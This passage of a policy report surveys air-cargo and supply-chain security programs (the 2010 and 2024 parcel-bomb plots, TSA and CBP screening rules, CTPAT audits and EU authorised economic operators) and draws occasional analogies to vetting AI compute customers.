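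TSA then encouraged more manufacturers, warehouses and distribution centers to join. *Cargo Screening Program Expanded*, a notice from the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the benefit as certification to pack, secure and hand over cargo with no screening or fees later in the chain. This is close to what a European known consignor gets. TSA has published the names of certified forwarders and independent screening companies, but there appears to be no public total for the whole program since the 2011 figure.

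## The parcel-bomb plots of 2010 and 2024

The August 2010 screening deadline applied to cargo loaded in the United States. Cargo from abroad was harder to check because TSA's certified facilities were all in the United States and the agency could not inspect a foreign warehouse without permission. Less than three months after the deadline, someone in Yemen shipped two bombs addressed to Chicago.

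### October 2010

The senders left two parcels with courier offices in Sana'a, Yemen, one for UPS and one for FedEx. Each held a printer with explosives in its toner cartridge. Saudi intelligence learned of the plot and passed on the tracking numbers. On 29 October 2010, the authorities found one parcel in Dubai and the other at East Midlands Airport in England. Al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen later claimed responsibility.

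Police and explosives officers in England examined the parcel early that morning, found nothing and lifted their cordon. They discovered the device only when they searched again, after officials in Dubai had found the matching one. The searchers had known exactly which parcel to examine, so a routine check of unselected cargo would probably have done no better. The bombs had already traveled on several flights, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Enhanced Air Cargo Advance Screening (ACAS)* (2025).

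Both couriers were reputable companies with security programs, but neither knew the senders. Yemeni police arrested a student whose details were on the paperwork, then released her because somebody else had used her identity. The mistake was to assume that a parcel could be trusted once a trusted carrier had accepted it, because a carrier's good standing is evidence of how it handles parcels but not of who filled them.

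Governments reacted first with bans. The United States stopped air cargo from Yemen and Somalia and barred large toner cartridges from passenger planes. These bans offered little protection against a different device from a different country, so officials also looked for a way to identify suspicious shipments in advance.

### Checking each shipment before loading

Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had required airlines to send it details of their cargo since 2003. But on long flights the details were due only four hours before landing, so a plane carrying a bomb could be over the Atlantic before CBP knew what was on board. The Air Cargo Advance Screening program moved the deadline to before the cargo is loaded. It began as a voluntary pilot in December 2010 and became mandatory in June 2018. In July 2017, while the program was still voluntary, a terrorist group shipped bomb components from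 Turkey to Australia, planning to assemble them and set off the bomb on a passenger flight.

Under the 2018 rule, the airline, or a forwarder filing in its place, sends CBP six pieces of information about each shipment: the shipper's name and address, the recipient's name and address, a description of the goods, the number of packages, their weight and the air waybill number. CBP's computers compare these with law-enforcement and intelligence records, and an officer from CBP or TSA reviews the filings they flag. If the information is too vague to judge, the officer asks for more. If the risk seems high, the officer orders closer screening by a method TSA accepts. If the evidence points to a bomb, CBP forbids the airline to load the parcel. The airline can't fly the cargo until it has resolved any question the officers raise.

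Unlike the known shipper rule, this program gives no sender a trusted status. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) assesses every shipment separately, whoever sends it. But the assessment depends on what the sender wrote on the form. A filer who can't reasonably verify a detail may report what it reasonably believes to be true, so a sender with a plausible name and an ordinary description might attract no attention. The Yemeni bombers, who were less careful, addressed their parcels to synagogues, using the names of historical figures. CBP cites this as the kind of odd match between sender and recipient that shipment data can expose.

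### Europe's private validators

In August 2011, the same month TSA gave up its plan for private validation firms, the European Union adopted a rule that relied on such firms. An airline that wants to fly cargo into the EU from an outside airport must be designated as an ACC3 (air cargo or mail carrier operating into the Union from a third-country airport). It needs a separate designation for each airport, and each designation lasts up to five years.

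At first, airlines could obtain the designation largely by declaring that they met the standards. Since July 2014 they have also needed a report from an independent validator who has visited the airport and examined how the airline accepts, screens and protects cargo. An EU member state's authority then decides whether to grant the designation. Airlines may accept cargo as secure from foreign forwarders and shippers that have also been validated, but must screen everything else. The EU exempts airports in countries whose cargo security it considers equivalent to its own.

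Sovereignty is probably one reason for using private validators. European officials have no right to inspect a cargo shed in another country, but a private validator can enter at the airline's invitation. However, the airline hires and pays the validator, which is the conflict of interest that worried commenters on TSA's plan. Leaving the final decision to a government reduces that danger but does not remove it.

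UPS and FedEx would presumably have passed such a visit in 2010. The European rule's requirement to screen cargo from unvalidated senders is more relevant to the Yemeni plot, though the search in England showed that screening can also fail.

### How the United States relies on foreign screening

TSA sends US officials to inspect airlines at foreign airports and assess the airports themselves, with the host government's cooperation. It also compares other countries' cargo-security programs with its own. TSA recognizes a program if its requirements are equivalent and visits confirm that the country applies them. An airline can then ask to follow the local rules instead of TSA's. All US-bound cargo from other countries remains subject to TSA's requirements. By June 2018, TSA had recognized the programs of the EU and 12 other countries. Customs services make similar agreements about trusted traders,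 but TSA's recognition concerns how a country secures cargo rather than which companies it has certified.

GAO audited these arrangements in 2018. In fiscal 2017, about 13 billion pounds of cargo arrived by air from more than 300 foreign airports, over 5 billion pounds of it on passenger planes. From 2012 to 2017, airlines complied fully in 84 percent of nearly 5,000 cargo inspections. Airports did less well, fully meeting international cargo standards in about 75 percent of some 570 assessments. By the end of 2017, foreign officials had fixed only about 40 percent of the problems TSA had identified. GAO accompanied TSA on 17 airline inspections at two airports and saw inspectors follow their procedures consistently, but the sample was too small to generalize from.

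These figures measure compliance, and GAO concluded that TSA could not tell from its own measures how effective its work was. For the recognition program, TSA counted the countries it had recognized, but that count can rise without cargo becoming safer. For airports, it recorded whether officials had fixed every problem, including those unrelated to cargo, so an unrepaired fence or a lapse in passenger screening could obscure progress on cargo. GAO recommended separate measures of results for the airport assessments, the airline inspections and the recognition program, and TSA agreed to all three.

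In a 2021 follow-up, GAO found that TSA and CBP had taken steps to measure effectiveness, and that TSA was tracking compliance data in response to the earlier recommendations. But the two agencies had no documented process to make sure they shared all the data each needed to judge risk. GAO also found serious faults in TSA's trial of a new cargo scanner.

The scanner uses computed tomography to build an image that a computer searches for signs of explosives. TSA tested it in working cargo facilities from January 2020 to April 2021. TSA couldn't use live explosives there, so it used the manufacturer's test kit to check whether image quality matched earlier laboratory results. TSA told GAO that a government laboratory had certified the kit's performance, but laboratory officials said they did not certify test kits. TSA therefore had no reliable estimate of how often the scanner would detect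 a bomb in daily use. The Department of Homeland Security agreed with GAO's recommendation to collect the missing data before approving such machines.

### July 2024

Over three days in July 2024, three parcels sent from Vilnius, Lithuania, caught fire: one at DHL's hub at Leipzig airport in Germany, one near Warsaw, Poland, and one at a DHL warehouse in Birmingham, England. A fourth failed to ignite. The Leipzig parcel was waiting for an onward flight, and the head of Germany's domestic intelligence service later told parliament that the plane would have crashed if the device had gone off in the air. Lithuanian prosecutors have linked the plot to Russian military intelligence. Russia denies involvement.

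As in 2010, the senders used a reputable carrier that did not know them. The main reforms did not apply to these parcels. The European designation rule covers flights from outside the EU, and the parcels started inside it. The American data program covers flights to the United States, and the parcels were not going there. Whatever screening they underwent did not reveal the devices.

American officials nevertheless saw a threat to their own flights. *The Transportation Security Administration's Response to the Cargo and Mail Security Threat* (2025), a TSA paper for a UN aviation meeting, says the agency issued two emergency directives to airlines. The first required more data on each shipment. The second imposed extra security measures on certain cargo from people without an "established business relationship" with the airline or a regulated agent. TSA intended the second directive largely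 as a stopgap while the industry worked out how to supply the new data.

### What counted as a business relationship

TSA restricts access to the directives, so the details come from the companies that had to follow them. *USA and Canada Alert* (2024), from FIATA, the international freight forwarders' federation, describes the requirements as of September 2024. Cargo from Europe and the former Soviet states could travel to or through the United States on a passenger plane only if the shipper was a known consignor or had an established relationship with the airline or forwarder. Mail, diplomatic pouches, US government shipments and items under 16 ounces were exempt.

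A shipper could show a relationship through an account that predated the measures, with physical and billing addresses and a record of payments or other business. It could also open a new account by supplying its business registration, contact details and payment information and signing a contract. An earlier version had also required a minimum number of shipments within 90 days, but TSA dropped that requirement. TSA later accepted electronic agreements in place of signed contracts, according to FIATA's *USA Alert*.

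These changes made the rule workable for new businesses but also weakened it. The first version required a history, which takes time to build. Under the revised version, documents were enough, and a front company can obtain a registration and a bank account fairly quickly.

The burden fell mainly on forwarders and small shippers. From 23 September 2024, forwarders had to confirm that every shipper in each consolidated load passed the test, according to BIFA's guidance for British forwarders, *Update on New TSA Requirements*. Some airlines reportedly refused all cargo from the affected regions. Korean Air told The Loadstar, a trade publication, that it had temporarily stopped selling space for shipments from Europe, the former Soviet states and the Middle East (*US importers need better visibility of every deal before goods are shipped*).

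Shippers who failed the test could still use cargo planes after enhanced screening. This revived the old distinction between passenger and cargo flights, even though the Leipzig parcel had been waiting for a cargo plane. The extra screening may have partly made up for the difference, but TSA was calling for better technology to detect incendiary devices.

TSA let the second directive expire in May 2025 and turned its measures into recommended practice. It cited improved security outcomes but published no figures. Its May paper said the emergency measures had "proved an effective means" of reducing the threat. TSA left that sentence out of the version it gave to an Asia-Pacific conference that summer.

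### Why the known customer came back

CBP made the data requirements permanent in November 2025, including a form of the known-customer test. Filers must now supply the recipient's email address and telephone number, the place where the goods were packed or collected, and the party that will actually receive them. The packing location matters because a company may list its headquarters as the shipper's address even when the goods come from a warehouse in another country.

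For shippers without an approved status, CBP also asks who holds the customer's account, when it was opened, how the customer pays and how often it ships. Filers classify customers on a scale from walk-ins to high-volume shippers, who account for about 80 percent of filings. CBP generally asks for more information about less established customers. For example, filings for occasional shippers, but not daily ones, must include the internet or hardware address of the device used to arrange the shipment. A walk-in customer must show a government photo ID, and whoever accepts the parcel must check that it matches the person. Such a check might have exposed the borrowed identity used in Sana'a.

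Knowing the customer had become useful again because shipment data is hard to interpret alone. An officer can learn little from a record of a box of printer parts without knowing whether the sender has shipped printer parts every week for six years or opened an account yesterday. Carriers already have much of this information and can supply it long before anyone installs better scanners at hundreds of foreign airports. Cloud companies likewise know how old an account is, how the customer pays and where the customer usually logs in from. The new test has a more modest purpose than the American rule that Congress overrode in 2007. A known customer's cargo still has to meet TSA's screening requirements, and the customer's history mainly helps officers choose which shipments to examine more closely.

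U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Update Enhanced Air Cargo Advance Screening (ACAS)* (2025) explains that the filer can leave out most of the added data if the shipper is a "Verified Known Consignor". CBP plans to accept both the EU's known consignors and TSA's known shippers, and it may refuse or withdraw recognition from a whole program or a single company. It describes these shippers as meeting rigorous standards and often undergoing audits. This description fits a European site that an inspector has visited much better than an American company whose name and address are in a database, but both would qualify for the same exemption.

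U.S. Customs and Border Protection estimates that the new rule will cost between $877 million and $1.04 billion over ten years. It could not put a monetary value on the benefits, so it calculated how often the rule would have to prevent an attack to justify the expense. The agency gave the industry until November 2026 to adapt before full enforcement, and has since extended that period to 1 May 2027.

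## CTPAT: how US customs certifies and validates companies

Customs and Border Protection (CBP) assesses air shipments individually, but it also runs a program that assesses companies. The Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT, or C-TPAT in older documents) started in November 2001 and covers goods that arrive by air, sea, road and rail. A company that joins agrees to secure its supply chain to CBP's standard and to let CBP check that it has done so. In return, CBP inspects less of its cargo.

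### The bargain

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials feared that terrorists would hide a weapon of mass destruction in a shipping container. The FBI and several research and business groups thought this unlikely but considered containers vulnerable. Almost 7 million containers a year came off ships at US seaports, according to GAO's *Cargo Security* (2005), and CBP said it could not physically inspect them all without disrupting trade.

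Much of a container's security depends on the foreign factory that fills it and the trucks and warehouses that handle it before it reaches a ship. American customs officers have no jurisdiction there, but American importers have leverage because they can take their business elsewhere. CBP uses that leverage through CTPAT by asking importers to have their suppliers and carriers either join the program or follow its security requirements.

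No law specifically required the program for its first five years. Congress wrote it into law in October 2006 with the Security and Accountability for Every Port Act (SAFE Port Act). Membership stayed voluntary, but the act created three tiers of benefits, set deadlines for CBP's checks, and required the agency to plan its work and keep proper records.

CBP itself vets members, revisits them, and decides how much of their cargo to inspect. It relies mostly on its own checks, unlike an airline that accepts a known shipper's cargo.

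### From a written profile to a site visit

A company applies online and signs an agreement to take part. Within 60 days it must submit a security profile, a written account of how it protects its supply chain. To prepare the profile, the company assesses itself against CBP's minimum criteria for its type of business. An importer, for example, needs written procedures for controlling the seals on loaded containers. The criteria in GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2026) fall under twelve headings, including cybersecurity, staff screening, checks on business partners and keeping pests out of cargo.

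CBP then has 90 days, where practicable, to compare the profile with the criteria and decide whether to certify the company. It also checks for past customs violations and unfavorable intelligence. In 2005, about 20 percent of applicants were not certified at first because of shortcomings in their profiles. CBP said it would help such companies correct their profiles rather than reject them for the shortcomings.

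A certified company enters Tier 1 and starts receiving benefits, even though CBP may not have visited its premises. CBP should make a site visit, which it calls validation, within a year where practicable. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2008) describes how validation worked at the time. A CBP specialist researched the company's sites, import history and shipping routes, then proposed which places to visit. The program's director approved the plan, and the company received at least 30 days' notice. On site, the specialist spent 4 to 12 hours asking questions, reading procedures and touring the facility. For an importer, the visits were supposed to include both foreign and domestic sites. CBP now conducts some visits virtually.

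The specialist reports what the company must fix and what it might improve. A company that meets the criteria moves to Tier 2, and one that clearly exceeds them can reach Tier 3.

| Tier | What CBP has established | Benefits the act allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1, certified | The company's written profile meets the criteria, and its record raises no objection | A limited reduction in the risk score of its shipments |
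| 2, validated | A visit has confirmed that the company's practices meet the criteria | Lower scores, fewer examinations, and priority when CBP searches cargo |
| 3, exceeding | The company does more than the criteria require and has sustained the effort | Still lower scores and fewer examinations, and faster release of cargo even during a security alert |

Few companies failed validation. By the end of 2007, CBP had validated 2,512 importers, placed 2,219 of them in Tier 2 and 233 in Tier 3, and suspended or removed the other 60. The low failure rate could mean that certification had kept out poor applicants, or that the validation visits were too lenient to find many problems.

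After validation, the member reviews its own security and updates its profile every year. CBP must validate the member again at least every four years. When the first repeat visits came due in 2007, CBP chose a three-year cycle for most members but, because of the risk of drug smuggling, annual visits for Mexican long-haul truckers.

The tiers originally mattered only to importers. Other members, such as customs brokers and shipping lines, received all their benefits when they were certified, before any site visit. CBP told GAO that it could find no further benefits to offer them, since their main benefit was being more attractive to importers. By 2026 CBP was sorting every kind of member into three levels, though it still used the tier numbers only for importers.

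A government could grade pre-verified compute customers similarly, giving them a modest allocation of chips after checking their documents and a larger one after a visit. CBP's difficulty with brokers suggests that this works only if the government can offer more at each level.

### How a tier changes the chance of inspection

CBP's Automated Targeting System gives each arriving shipment a risk score by applying hundreds of rules to the shipment's data, and CTPAT membership lowers that score. CBP examines high-risk shipments, often with X-ray or gamma-ray equipment and sometimes by unloading the container.

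The SAFE Port Act caps the reduction in a Tier 1 importer's risk scores at 20 percent of the high-risk threshold, but sets no such cap for Tiers 2 and 3. If the threshold were 100 points, a Tier 1 importer could have up to 20 points taken off each shipment's score. The full reduction would bring a container that scored 115 down to 95, below the threshold, but one that scored 130 would still be high-risk at 110.

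The reduction matters most for shipments near the threshold. Like known-shipper status, the reduction applies to the company, so a container that someone has tampered with also receives it. Other rules may still raise that container's score. CBP also inspects some cargo at random, and its officers can examine any shipment they choose.

In fiscal 2007, CBP reported that importers in the program faced 3.5 times fewer examinations than other importers. The tiers can't account for the whole gap, because companies with clean records would presumably have had lower scores anyway.

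Some benefits work outside the scoring system. Certified truckers and importers can use faster lanes at the Canadian and Mexican borders, and some ships can begin unloading sooner. Each member also has a CBP specialist to call with questions.

### Size and resources

CTPAT grew quickly at first, from about 1,700 companies in January 2003 to more than 7,300 in November 2004, although CBP had certified only about 4,200 of them. Membership has since grown more slowly, and the program's budget is now smaller than it was in 2007.

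| | 2004 | 2007 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | about 4,200 certified | 7,948 certified | almost 11,000 |
| Staff | 40 specialists | 156 specialists | 157 in total |
| Annual budget | about $18 million | about $55 million | $40.5 million |

The program reported that its members accounted for over 51 percent of US imports by value in fiscal 2023. Its budget has been $40.5 million a year since fiscal 2020, or roughly $3,700 per member. Site visits and continuing supervision make CTPAT far more expensive than the known shipper program's $8 address checks, even excluding members' own security spending.

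The staff are probably stretched. Visiting almost 11,000 members every four years means about 2,700 repeat visits a year. In 2007 CBP assumed that one specialist could complete 20 validations a year. At that rate, the repeat visits alone would occupy about 135 of the 157 staff, including those at headquarters. Virtual visits may take less time, but new applicants also need validating.

### 2005: benefits before verification

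GAO's first close audit of how CBP verified members' security ran from February to December 2004. Until that February, companies received benefits as soon as they applied, before CBP had read their security profiles. CBP then began withholding benefits until it had certified a company and, for importers, checked its record. Even then, a company could get fewer inspections before anyone had confirmed that its profile was true.

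CBP originally meant to validate every member within three years of certification. Three years into the program, it had validated 409 companies, about 10 percent of those it had certified, and had dropped the goal without setting another.

GAO also found that the validations were not rigorous. Members helped decide which parts of their security CBP would examine and which sites it would visit. CBP discouraged its specialists from using a set checklist because it did not want to appear to be conducting an audit. In one case, a large retailer imported the vast majority of its goods from Asia, but the validation team went to Central America. GAO saw only a handful of files, which CBP had chosen, and more than a third of the entries for validation dates in the program's database were incomplete, so neither source can show how common such mistakes were.

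CBP generally agreed with GAO's recommendations, which included clearer guidance for validations and a decision on how many members to validate. But it thought GAO had overemphasized validation. It argued that CTPAT was a voluntary partnership and was never meant to confirm that companies complied with a regulation. Members' cargo still faced random inspections and other checks.

GAO replied that CBP was giving companies a security benefit and had to make sure they deserved it. This seems the stronger argument, because although companies join voluntarily, the public bears part of the risk when CBP inspects less of their cargo. The other checks are also a weaker safeguard than CBP suggested, because members are less likely to undergo some of them.

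### 2008: visits that proved little

Between March 2005 and November 2007, CBP replaced its general guidelines with minimum criteria for nine of the ten trades in the program. It also stopped giving importers full benefits before validating them. The agency had nearly four times as many specialists as in 2004, and by the end of 2007 it had validated 79 percent of certified members.

In its next audit, in 2008, GAO examined what a validation proved. CBP had given its specialists an electronic questionnaire so they would all collect the same information. The questionnaire ranged from about 250 to more than 900 lines. Specialists could skip questions they thought irrelevant, but the software recorded every skipped question as "no". A "no" could therefore mean that the company lacked a security measure, that the measure did not apply, or that nobody had asked. GAO concluded that neither it nor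 CBP could reliably analyze the results.

CBP specialists could ask about security measures and look at them, but they did not test whether the measures worked. CBP considered direct tests impractical in a voluntary program that extends to foreign companies. Many members carry out their own security audits, which could have provided some of the missing evidence. CBP did not require its specialists to use those audits, and the eleven specialists whom GAO interviewed did not use them.

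CBP could also raise a company's tier before the company had fixed the problems found on the visit. In two of the three validation reports that CBP gave GAO as typical, CBP told the member that it qualified for Tier 2 or 3 but also listed changes the member had to make. No rule required the specialist to check later that the member had made them.

CBP also did not measure whether the program made cargo more secure. It had begun tracking sixteen figures, all of which describe how the program runs, including the reduction in examinations, members' satisfaction with CBP staff, and how quickly CBP handled applications. CBP said that deterrence is hard to measure because nobody can count the attacks terrorists decide not to attempt. GAO accepted this but suggested a partial substitute: recording the weaknesses found during visits and counting how many the companies fixed.

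The Department of Homeland Security and CBP agreed with all five recommendations. GAO later reported that CBP had set up a process to make sure members acted on validation findings.

### The trial of private validators in China

At the time, China did not allow CBP staff to validate supply chains on its territory, so importers that bought only from China could not reach Tier 2, however good their security was. The SAFE Port Act required CBP to test private validators for a year, and CBP decided to try them in China.

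The trial began in May 2007. CBP approved eleven firms, which had to carry liability insurance, sign confidentiality agreements and have no control over the companies they validated. A validator would visit the Chinese suppliers and send its findings to CBP, which would choose the tier. The importer paid for the visit.

CBP identified 304 eligible importers, all of which bought at least three-quarters of their imports from China. By December 2007, only 14 had shown interest and one had gone through a validation. A senior Homeland Security official told the Senate that members were mainly worried about cost and about sharing confidential business information with an outside firm.

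The importers also had limited reason to overcome those worries, because they already received Tier 1's reduced inspections. Europe's private validators had a much stronger position, because airlines needed their reports to fly cargo into the EU from most outside airports.

CBP had not prepared thoroughly either. It did not give the eleven validation firms its own questionnaire, so each had to develop one. It also had no standard procedure for reviewing what they sent, and saw no need to write one because only one validation was under way. The trial is therefore weak evidence of whether private validators would have done the job well. But it suggests that AI companies might hesitate to let an outside firm examine their computing projects, at least if they could rent nearly as many chips without doing so.

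### 2017: benefits that CBP could not show

By 2017 the program's main problem was its data. After an August 2015 update, CBP's records system sometimes changed the dates of members' certifications and security profiles without staff input, so staff had to check by hand which companies were due for a visit. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2017) reports that the field offices kept separate records and were completing the required validations, but that each office had devised its own method.

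CBP also could not show that members were getting the benefits it had promised. Since 2012 it had used a reporting tool to compare members' shipments with other companies' shipments, including how often it examined or held them and how long it took to process them. GAO found the data too unreliable to measure the benefits. Members may well have received them, and industry representatives generally spoke well of the program.

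The department agreed with both of GAO's recommendations. CBP gave the field offices a common tracking method in 2017. The benefits data took longer, partly because some members' accounts showed the wrong status. CBP finished correcting those accounts in March 2019.

### 2026: missing reviews and plans

GAO's latest audit found that CBP had neglected several duties under the SAFE Port Act, including an annual review of the minimum security criteria. Officials told GAO that CBP had updated the criteria only once since 2001, in 2020. That count leaves out the criteria CBP issued trade by trade between 2005 and 2007, unless the officials considered those the originals. Either way, more than a decade passed without a general update. Officials said they had reviewed the criteria for some trades since 2020, but they had no documentation of those reviews.

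The act also requires a five-year plan with goals and ways to measure results. CBP had not published one for CTPAT since November 2004. Senior officials had told the program's staff not to write a new plan because a wider one for the Office of Field Operations, the CBP division that runs CTPAT, would include it. The wider plan did not exist in May 2025, but CBP expected to release it by the end of the year.

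CBP had no annual plan matching its staff to its whole workload, and officials said they had not known that the law required one. CBP did plan its validation visits, but it had not estimated the time needed to deal with security incidents. This was partly because officials did not expect members to be involved in any, although GAO counted 480 members that were involved in incidents over five years.

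The department agreed with GAO's recommendations and promised a fuller work plan. GAO had been asking for better performance measures since 2003, and it warned that CBP might learn from them that members' security record had not improved and that it should stop lowering their risk scores.

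## Authorised economic operators and mutual recognition

CTPAT certifies companies only for US customs. A manufacturer that ships from Rotterdam to New York and Yokohama deals with three customs services, each of which could ask for its own security profile and visit its warehouses. To reduce this duplication, customs services have agreed on a common model for trusted traders, and many recognize members of one another's programs.

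The model comes from the World Customs Organization (WCO), an intergovernmental body of 186 customs services. In June 2005 the WCO adopted the SAFE Framework of Standards, a set of recommendations that members may put into law. A customs service that follows the Framework collects electronic data on cargo before it arrives and uses a consistent method to pick out risky shipments. It inspects outgoing cargo when the destination country has good reason to ask, and it gives benefits to companies that meet security standards.

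Those companies are authorised economic operators (AEOs), traders that a customs authority has certified as compliant, secure or both. The World Customs Organization wrote the detailed conditions in 2006 and added them to the Framework a year later so that customs services and businesses could find all the rules in one document (*SAFE Framework of Standards*, 2012). The conditions cover a company's record with customs, its bookkeeping and finances, and the security of its cargo, buildings, staff and trading partners. Each country decides how strictly to apply them and what to offer in return.

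The WCO issued the current edition of its SAFE Framework in September 2025. It places more emphasis on cooperation with environmental authorities and on the role of small businesses, according to Freight News' *WCO publishes its new SAFE Framework of Standards* (2025).

### How the European Union certifies traders

The EU passed its AEO law in April 2005, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on a Union position* (2012), and the program began operating in 2008. The EU has a single customs law, but national customs services apply it, so 27 authorities now vet traders for one program.

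They grant two authorizations, and a company may hold both. The first, for customs simplification (AEOC), gives easier access to simplified procedures, such as filing a short declaration when goods arrive and the details later. The second, for security and safety (AEOS), brings lighter security formalities when goods enter or leave the EU. The European Commission lists the criteria for each:

| Criterion | Customs simplification | Security and safety |
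|---|---|---|
| A clean record on customs and tax rules, and no related crimes | Yes | Yes |
| Proper record-keeping | Yes | Yes |
| Financial solvency | Yes | Yes |
| Practical competence or professional qualifications | Yes | No |
| Security and safety measures | No | Yes |

Separating the two authorizations makes sense because they cover different risks. A company can pay all the duty it owes and still fail to control who enters its loading dock.

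A company applies in the country where it keeps its main customs accounts and carries out at least some of the activities the authorization would cover. It submits a self-assessment questionnaire about its business with the application. Customs has 30 days to ask for anything missing. Customs officers then check the answers against the company's records and, for the security authorization, its premises. They normally have 120 days to decide. If they intend to refuse, the company first has 30 days to respond.

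The authorization has no expiry date, unlike an American screening facility's 36-month certificate. Customs monitors the company for as long as it holds the status, and the Commission's guidelines recommend visiting security AEOs at least every three years. If a company is less than three years old, customs must watch it closely during the first year of authorization. Every AEO must also tell customs about changes that could affect its status, such as losing its approval as a known consignor in air cargo.

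Once one country grants the status, all the others must recognize it. A company certified in Lisbon should receive lighter checks in Hamburg, even though no German official has examined it.

The number of authorizations grew from 512 in 2008 to 18,210 at the end of 2022, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Ovlašteni gospodarski subjekti* (2023), the Croatian edition of its Special Report 13/2023. AEOs took part in 74 percent of EU imports and 83 percent of exports in 2020, so lax vetting in one country could affect a lot of trade in the others.

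### The audit of 2023

The Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, had never audited the program before. Its audit covered 2019 to 2022. It visited Bulgaria, Denmark, Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain, which it chose using risk criteria such as the number of AEOs and the share that customs had reassessed. In each country it examined five applications, 30 import declarations, and files on how customs supervised companies after certifying them.

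The auditors also surveyed AEOs across the EU in autumn 2022 and received 3,259 replies, about 18 for every 100 authorizations. Some customs services posted the questionnaire on their websites instead of emailing it to every AEO, so the respondents may not be typical. The choice of countries also limits the findings, because the five they visited had issued only about one in six of the EU's authorizations. Germany, which they did not visit, had issued almost two in five.

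The application files revealed no major problems, and 82 percent of survey respondents were satisfied with the process. However, national authorities disagreed about which offenses should disqualify a company. EU law bars companies that have committed "serious or repeated" infringements of customs or tax rules from authorised economic operator status but does not define those terms. Bulgaria treats a customs offense as serious if the fine exceeds 25,000 leva, about €12,800. The Netherlands considers whether the crime carries a prison sentence of at least four years. Denmark, Ireland and Spain decide case by case. The same offense could therefore count as serious in Bulgaria but not in the Netherlands, even though both countries grant a status valid throughout the EU.

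Customs services that lack information about an applicant are supposed to consult their counterparts in other countries where the applicant does business. If the other service does not answer within 80 days, the law assumes that the applicant meets the criteria. This protects applicants from slow officials, but a company can also pass when the other service has unreported evidence against it. Services in 15 countries failed to answer 94 of 1,071 such requests during the audit period. Nobody knows how many of the unanswered requests concerned such companies.

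Customs services also supervised companies unevenly after granting them the status. In every file the auditors examined, customs had planned to check the company's security on site at least every three years, but some plans omitted regular visits to check other criteria, such as record-keeping. When a company had branches in several countries, the customs service that granted the status was supposed to combine the national monitoring plans into one, but none of the five had done so. Other countries also did not tell the granting service when a branch broke customs or tax rules, so it had no reason to reconsider the company's status.

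New AEO criteria took effect in 2016, and customs services had to reassess all 14,707 existing authorizations in full by May 2019. One of the five countries fully reassessed only 40 percent of its authorizations and partly reviewed the rest. Across the EU, national services recorded 13,003 reassessments in the Commission's database, but they used the database inconsistently, so the Commission could not give the auditors an accurate count of AEOs that had lost their status.

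The auditors also found faults in the automatic systems that process import declarations. Three countries wrongly accepted 7 of 90 AEO declarations, including some that listed alcohol or tobacco as low-value goods or private parcels. Customs charged the correct duty in these cases. The auditors chose the declarations for their risk, so the result is not an error rate for AEOs in general.

### Benefits that depend on the country

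EU law generally entitles AEOs to fewer inspections than other traders, advance notice when customs selects a shipment for checking, and priority during the check. In the survey, 60 percent of AEOs had noticed fewer inspections, 49 percent had received advance notice, and 35 percent had received priority.

One country had cut inspections of AEOs by half, while another considered AEO status only in some cases when choosing which traders to inspect. Some countries gave benefits only to AEOs in certain roles, such as importer or recipient of the goods. In those countries, a certified freight forwarder could receive no benefits even though it had passed the same checks.

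Some of this is lawful. Customs can inspect risky goods whoever owns them, and it may withhold notice if a warning would undermine the inspection. Dutch Customs normally notifies security AEOs of an inspection when their goods enter the country, while other traders learn of it only when the goods are being unloaded, but it warns AEOs that this exception applies to them. We therefore can't tell from the survey figures how often customs services broke the rules, although the differences between countries suggest that case-by-case caution isn't the only explanation.

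Recognition between member states often failed, although the law requires it. Only the Netherlands routinely copied the details of other countries' AEOs from the Commission's database into its own clearance system. Elsewhere, a foreign AEO received benefits only if officers knew about its status, so it usually had to tell them. Spain recognized foreign AEOs only if they had registered there as taxpayers, and Denmark only after it had issued them a technical number. Bulgaria did not recognize them at all.

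Apart from Bulgaria, the obstacles the auditors described were mostly administrative, though a Spanish officer might have some reason to doubt a status granted under another country's definition of a serious offense. National systems did not read the shared list, and the departments that certified companies rarely worked closely with those that selected cargo for inspection. A government list of pre-verified compute customers could fail in the same way if providers' account-opening systems did not check it.

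The auditors still concluded that the program helps legitimate trade, improves security and protects EU revenue. Their evidence is stronger on how customs runs the program than on what it achieves. National services report performance data voluntarily, and the number of countries supplying each AEO figure ranged from 9 to 26. The figures cover, for example, AEOs' share of trade and how often customs checks AEOs. The Commission had set no numerical targets, so neither it nor the auditors could measure how much safer or faster trade had become.

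In its replies, *The Authorised Economic Operators*, the European Commission accepted all the recommendations. These included clarifying what counts as a serious or repeated offense, requiring customs services to answer one another's inquiries, and measuring performance better, all by 2025. But the Commission said it could not promise what future legislation would contain or guarantee results that depended on member states, such as whether they granted the benefits. It had visited all the member states between 2019 and 2022 and found some of the same problems. It also said it had been checking the quality of the database since 2021.

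### From visits to open systems

The EU has since revised its customs law. According to a draft European Parliament report, the Commission's 2023 proposal cited the auditors' findings of inconsistent practice and weak monitoring. The proposal would have required customs authorities to monitor AEOs at least every three years. Parliament approved the final text, a new Union Customs Code, on 16 September 2026.

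The code keeps AEO status and adds a "trust and check" category for companies willing to give customs access to their electronic systems. These companies must also provide comprehensive information on the movement and compliance of their goods. In return, customs intervenes less. According to EU4Armenia, an EU information site, the most reliable of them will be able to release goods into the EU market without any active customs intervention.

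Suppose an importer orders 500 office chairs. If it is an AEO, it files a declaration, and customs may inspect the shipment or examine the paperwork later. If customs does neither, an error might go unnoticed until officers sample the company's records on their next visit, perhaps two years away. If the importer is a trust and check trader, customs can look at its records as the chairs move. A computer could compare the number of chairs on the supplier's invoice with the number the warehouse recorded, and alert an officer within days if 600 arrived.

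Customs will still need to vet the company first, since it is relying on the company's own systems. A dishonest importer could falsify its stock records just as it could a declaration, but it would have to keep invoices, transport data and stock records consistent, which takes more effort than falsifying one form. Customs also needs staff and software to use the data. According to Mondaq's *EU co-legislators agree on UCC proposal*, a new EU Customs Authority will analyze import and export data centrally through a shared data hub.

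Governments could similarly offer less frequent audits to compute customers that continuously share usage records, though AI companies might be as wary of this as they are of outside inspectors.

Trust and check has no track record yet. The code enters into force 20 days after publication in the EU's Official Journal, according to a Commission statement carried by the Cyprus News Agency. The consultancy EY expected the code to apply 12 months after publication and the data hub to open in phases. On that timetable, companies could use the new status in autumn 2027 at the earliest, and they probably would not get all its benefits until the hub is working.

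### How governments recognize each other's traders

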